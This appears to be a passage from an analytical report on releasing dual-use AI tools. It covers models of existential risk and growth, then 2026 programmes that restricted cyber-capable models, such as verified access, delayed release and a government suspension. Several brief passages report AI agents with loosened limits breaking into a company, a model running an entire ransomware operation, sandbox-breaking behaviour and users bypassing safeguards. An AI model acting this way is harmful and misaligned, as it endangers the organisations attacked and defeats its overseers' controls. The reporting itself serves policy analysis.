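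If the main threat is the arrival of very powerful AI, a tool that speeds up AI development leaves less time to prepare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powerful AI is due in ten years with a 20% chance of disaster, and that each year of preparation lowers this chance by one percentage point. A tool that brings the AI forward by five years raises the chance to 25%. It also avoids five years of background risk, but at 0.1% a year that reduces the risk by only half a percentage point.

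A year's delay is worthwhile if the preparation done in that year lowers the transition risk by more than the background risk of waiting. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, each year of preparation must lower the transition risk by just over 0.1 percentage points. People who favour speed because of background risk must therefore think that this risk is much higher or that extra preparation achieves almost nothing.

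Bostrom describes an argument for the second of these, found in the writings of the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, that society prepares seriously for a dangerous technology only once a large research effort is under way. Starting that effort early would then leave more time for serious preparation, because researchers would still have a long way to go. Losing the years before the effort begins would do little harm if nobody used them to prepare. But Bostrom also gives reasons to expect delay to help. Research on controlling superintelligence had barely begun when he wrote, and he thought it plausible that it would advance greatly over several decades.

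Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a way to judge particular uses of AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) separates applications at the edge of AI progress from those that feed back into it. A program that helps countries negotiate could attract investment to AI and bring powerful AI sooner, or draw talented people away from other AI work and delay it. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small, so the program's direct benefits should decide the matter. A program that automates research is different, since progress in automating one field may spill over into others. For such applications, Forethought compares two quantities:

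- the expected benefit of having the application earlier;
- how much better prepared the world would be if people did not pursue the application and powerful AI arrived later as a result.

If each year of preparation lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, a research tool that brings powerful AI forward by six months raises it by half a point. The tool is worth having if safety researchers can use it to lower the chance by two points, but not if they can lower it by only a quarter of a point. Forethought leaves these quantities open because people disagree about how bad it would be for powerful AI to come sooner. It thinks some applications will do more good than harm on any view, and that forgoing them will become more harmful as AI does more of the world's important work.

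A tool that helps AI developers and safety researchers equally still leaves society less prepared for powerful AI, unless research is the only preparation that matters. If the tool doubles the pace of both groups and powerful AI comes in five years instead of ten, safety researchers still complete ten years' worth of work. But legislators, courts and diplomats have only five years, and many of them can't work twice as fast.

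The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but not the other way around. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk and nanotechnology 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the second danger, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers and the total is 28%. But if the extra time lowers the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the total is 19%, and delaying superintelligence is slightly better.

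*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers this the strongest argument for hastening superintelligence, because synthetic biology might one day let anyone cause an existential catastrophe. But people can also change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the other dangerous ones, which leaves just as much time to prepare for superintelligence. A funder who worries about engineered viruses can decline to pay for work that makes them easier to build, without also funding faster AI.

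Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that advancing a protective application by even a few weeks may put it ahead of the danger it addresses, as when a screening system is ready before AI can help people make new pandemic viruses. Some protective applications are themselves dual-use, since better coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power.

### What the growth models assume and find

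The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner have studied whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely. Their simplest model has only state risk, meaning that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology, which keeps advancing. If that chance never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, however fast technology advances. If it eventually falls towards zero, faster growth means less time spent at each dangerous level along the way.

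Suppose technology passes through three stages of 20 years each, with yearly risks of catastrophe of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05%, and the risk is zero after that. The total risk is about 9%. Moving through the stages twice as fast cuts it to about 4%, even though the most dangerous stage begins after 10 years instead of 20 and people would see the danger rise sooner. Stopping permanently at any of the three stages would make catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about returning to the world of 1924, where life might have been safer but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

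The simple model gives no reason to expect a safe future, so they add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. The main assumptions are:

- Better technology lets people consume more, but makes catastrophe more likely if the planner does nothing.
- The planner can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all the proceeds of growth on safety.
- Extra consumption is worth less to people the richer they are.
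- The planner cares less about later years than earlier ones, but otherwise chooses the best policy.

At first people are poor, so the planner sacrifices no consumption for safety and the danger rises. Later they have more to lose and need extra consumption less, so the planner spends more on safety and the danger falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have described one for pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number called γ, which must be greater than one. If γ is one or less, the danger never falls quickly enough and catastrophe is eventually certain.

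In their worked example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's yearly risk is 0.1%. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of lasting survival is about 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' technological progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The economists chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

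The ten-year leap removes yearly risks that add up to about 1.1%, so a tool that caused it would do more harm than good if its misuse added more than that to total existential risk. Very few tools could move the whole world forward by ten years, and a much smaller risk of misuse would outweigh the benefit of a less powerful one.

The result also depends on everything speeding up together. In another example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival can fall to zero. A dual-use AI model that doubles the speed at which companies invent things but does nothing for regulators is closer to this example than to the one in which everything speeds up together.

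Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by treating each new technology as an experiment that might go wrong. If ten experiments each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% whether people run them over ten years or five. Only skipping some of them would lower it. Speed raises the total if experiments are more dangerous when several run at once, and lowers it if they are less dangerous together.

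A planner who responds well can make speed safer under a wider range of conditions, partly because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, protects people against accidents in every laboratory in a city, though each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model overemphasises shared precautions and that speed would probably not lower the risk in other plausible models.

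A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, although transition risk can limit how high it is. 2PM goes too far in taking the research to show that slowing down is usually the more dangerous choice. A positive rate could still be lower than today's, and the 2024 version warns that its results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. Faster growth lowers risk in the model partly because it leads the planner to regulate severely sooner. The economists also cite work arguing that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

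In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers when a society should keep using AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and when it should stop. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, one version of his model assumes very fast growth and a 1% chance each year that AI ends the world. Over forty years, the chance of extinction would be about one in three.

The answer depends heavily on γ. If γ is one (log utility), Jones finds that large gains in consumption can be worth about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is two or more, people should be far more cautious.

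A simplified version of the gamble shows why. Suppose death has a value of zero and life today has a value of five, on a scale where 1% more consumption adds 0.01. With γ at one, consuming 20 times as much adds about three, so people should accept up to a 3/8 chance of extinction (about 38%). With γ at two, the same increase adds only 0.95 and no increase can add more than one, so people should refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-six chance of extinction, even if AI could make them infinitely rich. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a planner with risk aversion above one tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

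Jones weighs the risk of extinction against gains in consumption, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly ask how to make extinction least likely. They object to the assumption, common in earlier work, that the world would be perfectly safe if development stopped. Dropping that assumption changes the answer a lot for someone who expects a nuclear war, but very little for someone who thinks AI is the main danger. Neither model separates how much a tool helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, so neither can show whether a particular dual-use capability should be released.

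Both also depend on whose future counts. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that concern for people already alive favours speed, because they may die before the benefits arrive. A 70-year-old with a fatal disease has more to gain from a faster cure than someone who will be born in 2100, who mainly needs humanity to survive until then.

A critic responding to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speed may fail if the most dangerous stage is dangerous enough, as it might be with AI that matches human abilities. That danger alone doesn't refute the state-risk model, since people have to pass through the stage anyway and faster growth would still shorten their time in it. But the critic also mentions making the stage less dangerous by spending more on safety without slowing growth. If that safety work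 takes a fixed number of years, reaching the stage early would leave less of it done in time.

### Whether likely failure justifies a gamble

High default risk suggests another argument, which doesn't depend on speed. A football team that is losing in the last minute may send its goalkeeper forward, which makes it more likely to concede another goal but also more likely to equalise. Similarly, if humanity is on course to fail, a tool that strengthens everyone might improve the chance of survival, because it seems to make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

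Suppose possible outcomes follow a bell curve, and humanity survives if the outcome is above a certain threshold. The standard deviation measures how spread out the outcomes are. The table shows what happens if a tool doubles the standard deviation without changing the average.

| Outcome needed to survive | Chance of survival without the tool | Chance with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 16% | 31% |
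| One standard deviation below average | 84% | 69% |

The gamble helps in the first row because an outcome that was one standard deviation away is now only half a standard deviation away. It hurts in the second row for the same reason. Widening the spread moves the chance of survival toward 50% but never past it, so the gamble is worth considering only for someone who thinks humanity will probably fail.

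The calculation also assumes that the average outcome stays the same, but amplifying good and harm equally may well change it. Suppose the outcome is the good that people do minus the harm, and humanity survives if the good is larger. If harm exceeds good by one standard deviation on average, the chance of survival is 16%. A tool that doubles both good and harm doubles the spread and harm's average lead, so the chance is still 16%. The tool improves the odds if good and harm are equal on average but humanity needs a surplus of good to overcome some obstacle that the tool doesn't affect. If that surplus was one standard deviation before the tool, the chance rises from 16% to 31%. A pessimist who uses this argument therefore has to explain why humanity is likely to fail, as well as how likely failure is.

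The argument also works badly for state risk, which is more like a long series of safe bets than a single desperate one. If the background risk is 1% a year, a tool that doubled the spread of each year's outcomes would cut humanity's chance of surviving a given year from 99% to about 88%, and its chance of surviving 50 years from about 61% to less than 1%. Someone who thinks the total risk is high can therefore still have strong reason to avoid widening the spread.

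People also disagree about how high default risk is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the danger from AI by listing four ways humanity might survive:

- scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- governments ban the research that would make it so;
- powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals.

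Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Destruction is more likely than not only if each has at least an 84% chance of failing. Reasonable people could put the chance that a worldwide ban on AI research fails at 50% or at 90%, for example, so one may see the gamble as humanity's best hope while another sees it as reckless. For someone who thinks the two rows of the table are equally likely to describe the world, the gamble doesn't change the average chance of survival.

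Even if failure is certain, that may not justify strengthening everyone. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is bound to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so a fall that might have broken a few bones would kill her. They use the example to argue that if AI is bound to fail at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure could make it worse, because the AI would be more powerful by then. They offer this as a puzzle and discuss several replies, such as putting a net under the climber.

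The bell curve leaves out how much worse some failures are than others. A collapse that leaves a billion people alive is far better than extinction, and the survivors might eventually recover. A gamble that raises the chance of success could also turn many smaller disasters into extinction. This objection holds unless every failure would mean extinction anyway, just as extra height makes a fall no worse for a climber who is already high enough to die from one.

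Finally, whoever takes this gamble takes it for everyone. Suppose a developer who believes humanity has a 16% chance of survival publishes the weights of a powerful model to widen the spread of possible outcomes. If the true chance was 84%, the developer has lowered it to 69% for billions of people who had no say. Among many developers, the most pessimistic is the most likely to act, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. Forethought considers it an advantage that people can speed things up without first building consensus. That is an advantage for a useful application that almost everyone would welcome, but it is a reason for caution when human survival is at stake.

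Holding a tool back also leaves other people exposed to dangers it might have reduced. But a developer can't take the weights back after publishing them, so waiting a year keeps both options open. This favours waiting unless the background risk is so high that the harm from a year's delay outweighs the value of being able to reconsider.

The table applies these arguments to a tool that helps good and bad actors equally and that someone might misuse to cause an existential catastrophe. A risk is outside the technology if it comes from something else. For example, if the tool is an AI model, nuclear war is an outside risk.

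| Default risk | Source of the risk | How it affects the case for the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High | Outside the technology | Favours the tool if it brings a safer era closer and its yearly misuse risk is below b(s − 1). |
| Low | Outside the technology | Gives little reason to hurry. Even a small misuse risk can outweigh the danger that the tool removes. |
| High | The technology itself | Favours holding back tools that speed up the technology more than they help people prepare. A gamble makes sense only if humanity will probably fail and the tool doesn't worsen the average outcome. |
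| Low | The technology itself | Makes extra preparation less valuable, so the tool's other benefits count for more. Widening the range of outcomes would lower the chance of survival. |

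## How capabilities are restricted in practice, and who bears the cost

A developer or government that decides to hold back a dual-use tool must also choose how to do it. Every method stops some attackers, misses others and burdens honest users. In 2026 AI companies and the US government tried several methods on models that find software flaws, and the results give some idea of what each method achieves.

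### Ways to hold a capability back

The table compares eight methods. A developer can combine them, for example by delaying a release and then refusing some requests.

| Method | Whom or what it stops | How it leaks | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not developing the capability | All use of that developer's version | Another developer builds it | Everyone who would have benefited |
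| Leaving material out of training | Answers that depend on that material | Users supply it, or the model infers it | Students and researchers in that field |
| Refusing requests | People who ask openly | Attackers hide their purpose | Defenders whose work resembles an attack |
| Verified access | People who can't prove who they are or what they do | Stolen accounts; dishonest insiders | Small firms and newcomers |
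| Delayed release | Everyone outside the first group, for a while | A rival releases an equivalent | Defenders outside the first group |
| Export control | Users abroad | Theft, smuggling, foreign developers | Foreign defenders, and sometimes domestic ones |
| Liability | Careless releases by developers who can pay | Developers with little money | Developers, and customers through higher prices |
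| Lower funding score | Proposals near the cut-off | Other funders | Applicants with useful dual-use projects |

Not developing a capability is the only way to ensure that it can't be stolen from the developer, but other developers can still build it. Leaving dangerous material out of training works best when the danger depends on specialised facts, as it may with some viruses. It works badly for hacking, which can come from general skill at coding and reasoning, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview.

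Liability and funding scores don't directly block anything. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A developer that could pay in full faces an expected cost of $10 million, which would justify a lot of testing. A developer with only $50 million can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $500,000, even if its model is just as dangerous.

Taking points off dual-use proposals mostly affects borderline ones. If a funder supports everything that scores at least 80 out of 100 and takes five points off dual-use work, it will reject a project that would have scored 82 but still fund one that would have scored 95. The projects it rejects because of the deduction are those that would have narrowly qualified, and they may not be the most dangerous. To discourage dangerous work, the funder would have to take off more points when the possible harm is greater.

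### When defenders and attackers make the same request

A company that refuses dangerous requests may not be able to tell them from safe ones by their wording alone. OpenAI gives the example of someone who wants to check that a repair for a published flaw in website software works, and asks GPT-5.5 to write and document an exploit for the flaw. By default they get a warning or a refusal, because a thief looking for unrepaired websites could send the same request. OpenAI treats the request differently if it comes from a defender it has verified.

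Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers send the same request. A filter based only on the request's wording must allow all 10,000 or none. If the company also checks who is asking, and approves 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers, it helps 8,910 defenders and five attackers. That is a great improvement, but the company still turns away 990 defenders, and five attackers are too many if one could cause a disaster.

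*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how safety controls on AI services hindered Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026. The company's security team wanted AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. This meant giving the model the intruder's commands and exploit code, and the safety controls on the commercial services the team tried blocked the work. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

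The intruders were OpenAI test agents running with loosened safety limits, so they were less restricted than the commercial models their victim had tried to use.

The episode is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender at a critical moment. An open model some months behind the best closed ones was good enough for this job, though a victim without Hugging Face's expertise might not have been able to switch models so quickly. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands. He acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules he recommends, and he concedes that the danger is real.

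### Differential access

Differential access, a strategy that researchers proposed in 2025, aims to give defenders an advantage by controlling who gets advanced hacking capabilities. The proposal objects that developers often decide on release by considering misuse, without asking which defenders could safely use the capability. If they keep it from all defenders, attackers who get something similar elsewhere will pull ahead. The proposal describes three approaches:

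- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes the tool widely available or encourages particular defenders to adopt it, for example with subsidies.
- **Manage access.** For riskier capabilities, the developer checks who its customers are and controls what each can do.
- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking at the level of a nation state, only a few vetted defenders get access, under close monitoring.

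Developers would first assess what the model can do, including what others might build with it. They would then decide what they want to protect and choose which defenders get access, based on how much society depends on them and how safely they can handle the model. To protect widely used open-source software, for example, a developer might give a model that finds flaws to the software's maintainers and vetted researchers before anyone else.

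The organisations that most need protection are often the least able to handle a powerful model. A hospital, for example, may have hardly any security staff, yet under the proposal defenders are generally expected to be more capable as the model becomes more dangerous. One of the proposal's solutions is for a government or developer to keep the strongest model and use it to stage mock attacks on other organisations. The hospital would learn where it is vulnerable without having the model, but would still need someone to fix the weaknesses.

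The proposal is a way to organise decisions and does not measure how well any of the three approaches works. The 2026 programmes provide a first test.

### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic came close to denying access by default when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave its Mythos Preview model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

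Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability "barely moves the needle" when only 200 organisations have it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). But the programme reaches further than that number suggests, because many of the organisations write software that others rely on. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

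Later in June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has classifiers that pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Help Net Security reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that testers found no universal way around the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours. So the delay lasted about two months for most purposes, but members of the public still had to wait for advanced security work.

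### OpenAI's Trusted Access

OpenAI relied on identity checks from the start. In April it released GPT-5.4 Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to users who verified their identity, as CyberScoop reports. It now uses its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to decide who can use the models in Daybreak, its wider security effort. OpenAI allows members to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

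In June OpenAI started letting vetted security companies build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its own code-scanning product, and promised to make the model available in partners' products too, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A clinic that would never apply for access could benefit this way through the company that already looks after its computers.

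### The suspension of June 2026

On 13 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it turned both models off worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Officials had reportedly learned that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards in public ones.

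The administration also stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the suspension was a response to a weakness that Anthropic said many openly available models shared.

A rule against foreign users therefore also cut American defenders off from the models for a little over two weeks. It did not affect attackers who ran open-weight models on their own computers. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the only defenders to lose access would have been foreign, but some of them maintain software that Americans use. Such a short suspension probably left few extra flaws unrepaired, but it gave every customer reason to worry about depending on a model that could disappear overnight. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also warn that improvised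 bans could discourage developers from telling the government about dangerous capabilities they discover.

### What verification asks of defenders

On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let approved professionals use its less powerful models with fewer safeguards. All members can now use the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

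| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target waiting time | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, studying malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None set | 25 |

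An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid account and government photo identification. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with professional qualifications and supplies evidence of recent work. Most members must also let Anthropic keep data on how they use the models, so that it can look for misuse.

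A large bank can easily meet these requirements, but they are harder for a new testing firm or a beginner. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting flaws. Otto, the reporter who found a critical flaw with free AI models, had no such record when he began. Two days is also a long wait during a break-in, which is why Ondrejka wants emergency approval for victims of major incidents.

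To test the tiers, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges, five times each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the model succeeds at practically the same rate without any safeguards. Preventing misuse of Red Team Access therefore depends almost entirely on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

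These figures don't show how often the safeguards obstruct honest work, but a change in November gives some indication. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the earlier blocks weren't preventing anything dangerous.

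Anthropic has also loosened access for companies by letting those with an enterprise account use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. But from 15 December even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant logins, because a thief who stole a member's account would bypass the identity check.

### How much defenders repaired

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them are rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The survey produced just 33 reports, and organisations classified their findings differently.

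Far fewer flaws have been repaired. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 repairs, or about 7% of the flaws found. That may be an undercount, since organisations don't announce every repair to their own systems. Anthropic reported in May that open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had told them about. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

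Claude Security, meanwhile, had helped companies fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The comparison suggests that access to the strongest model mattered less than having someone ready to fix the flaws.

Outside critics question some of Anthropic's figures. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 repairs in September, more than twice as many as Garrity found on its detailed list.

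Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the list has more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than repaired ones. But those 247 are only 9% of the list, which is consistent with the claim. Most of the other findings have not been repaired yet, so the share of false alarms could rise.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. If he is right, keeping Mythos private did little to delay attackers, because they could already find the same flaws. Some outside evidence contradicts him. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. His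 criticism about the details is stronger, because independent researchers would need them to check how much better the model is.

### What the record of misuse can show

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malware and deceiving people, and rarely for new kinds of attack. But in July 2026 a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, the first documented case of its kind. Someone also hacked Thailand's finance ministry using a freely available program that ran autonomously.

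The small number of novel attacks doesn't show that restrictions work. Attackers may have been unable to get the best models, but they may also not have needed them, or may have used open-weight models, which these reports don't cover. The repairs made during Project Glasswing also don't show what restriction added, because defenders would have made some of them even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

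A fair test would need comparable groups. Anthropic's 50 original partners had the model about two months before the 150 that joined in June, but it chose the two groups differently, so a difference in break-ins might have other causes. More organisations now want Red Team Access than Anthropic can review promptly, so it could process qualified applications in random order and compare repairs and break-ins among those admitted early and late. This would measure how much defenders gain from access, but not how many attacks Anthropic prevents by keeping other people out, because nobody can observe what those people would have done.

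Ondrejka suggests three simpler measurements: how long approved defenders wait for access, how often models refuse their legitimate requests, and how much defenders rely on foreign models for sensitive work. These would at least show how much a restriction burdens the people it is meant to help.

### The case for restriction and two objectors

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the security company Aisle, opposes restricting cyber-capable AI models but states the case for it well. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she says a capable model compresses years of expertise into something easy to use, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can slow the spread of a capability, raise its cost and gain time.

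That time is valuable when a few organisations can repair software for everyone else. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla. A Mozilla engineer says each generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, although Mythos 5.2 still found bugs at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. Defenders may therefore need a new head start with each model. A security firm that Anthropic does not name found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 discovered were missed by every other leading model it tested. An attacker using one of those models would probably have missed them too.

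Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, and can check their software before releasing it. He thinks AI helps skilled attackers less than it helps defenders, because such attackers can already break into almost any organisation. This is a good point about skilled attackers, but the case for restriction is mainly about people who lack those skills.

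He would make the best closed models widely available and monitor them for abuse. He expects attackers to avoid monitored models and use open-weight ones, which are only months behind. That would leave defenders with the better tools. The reports that Happe and colleagues reviewed show that some attackers use monitored models, so the proposal depends on companies catching those attackers quickly.

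Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help attackers work unseen, but considers it far more dangerous for the world's servers to run on models under Chinese control. He doesn't estimate the size of either danger. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 illustrates his concern, but using a model to study a log is much less risky than letting it issue commands to servers.

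Baloo's main objection is that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders are already short of time, staff and tools. Large companies can hire people to make up for a missing tool, but small ones can't. She thinks policymakers should ask whether the total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage to attackers, as US officials do when they decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret. The question is sensible, but she offers no figures to answer it. Aisle has an interest in the answer, since it uses both leading closed models and open-weight ones in its work.

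Wider access could also add to the reports that volunteer maintainers already struggle to review. Baloo notes that the maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing reports.

### Earlier controls on security tools

Baloo compares restrictions on AI models to US controls on encryption exports in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. The comparison is imperfect because these models, unlike encryption software, can write attacks.

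A closer precedent dates from 2013, when the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods added software for breaking into computers to their control list. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that the controls hindered routine research, such as sharing information across borders about security flaws. After protests from researchers and large companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to adopt the rules as written, and the participating countries narrowed them to allow legitimate security work. Governments can write exemptions for defenders, but an exemption that takes years to agree would come too late to be useful for a model that open alternatives match within months.

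### Speeding up defence instead

People can also leave dual-use tools unrestricted and speed up the development of tools that mainly help defenders. Forethought prefers this approach because it is more cooperative and easier. Almost everyone welcomes a useful defence, while trying to slow a technology creates conflict with the people building it. If campaigners persuade one company to abandon a profitable technology, another may take its place, but a single group can build a defence without anyone else's agreement. Forethought still thinks slowing risky forms of AI should be part of the effort, though it considers this less promising.

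The shortage of people to repair software is an obvious place to start. More than 30 open-source projects, including cURL and Python, have joined Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, according to ITPro. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. In May, it expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws, so the fund would provide about $9,000 for each if it paid for nothing else. That could buy a good deal of expert help with repairs, though the number of flaws has grown since then and users would still have to install the updates.

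Forethought acknowledges that extra money for defence may achieve little. Companies may already be building whatever is profitable, or may cut their own spending when a donor steps in. Automation could soon make the same work almost free, and a tool designed for today's models may not work with next year's. Forethought therefore suggests supporting work that markets neglect, or that AI will be slow to automate because it depends on people or biological experiments. For now, reviewing fixes for volunteer-run software fits this description well.

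Speeding up defence also doesn't take any capabilities away from attackers, and published repairs can even help them, as the case of exploit_agent showed. Biology needs even more preparation than software because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to build up than a software repair takes to write. Restricting access to a dangerous biological model for a few months would not give defenders enough time to build these from nothing.
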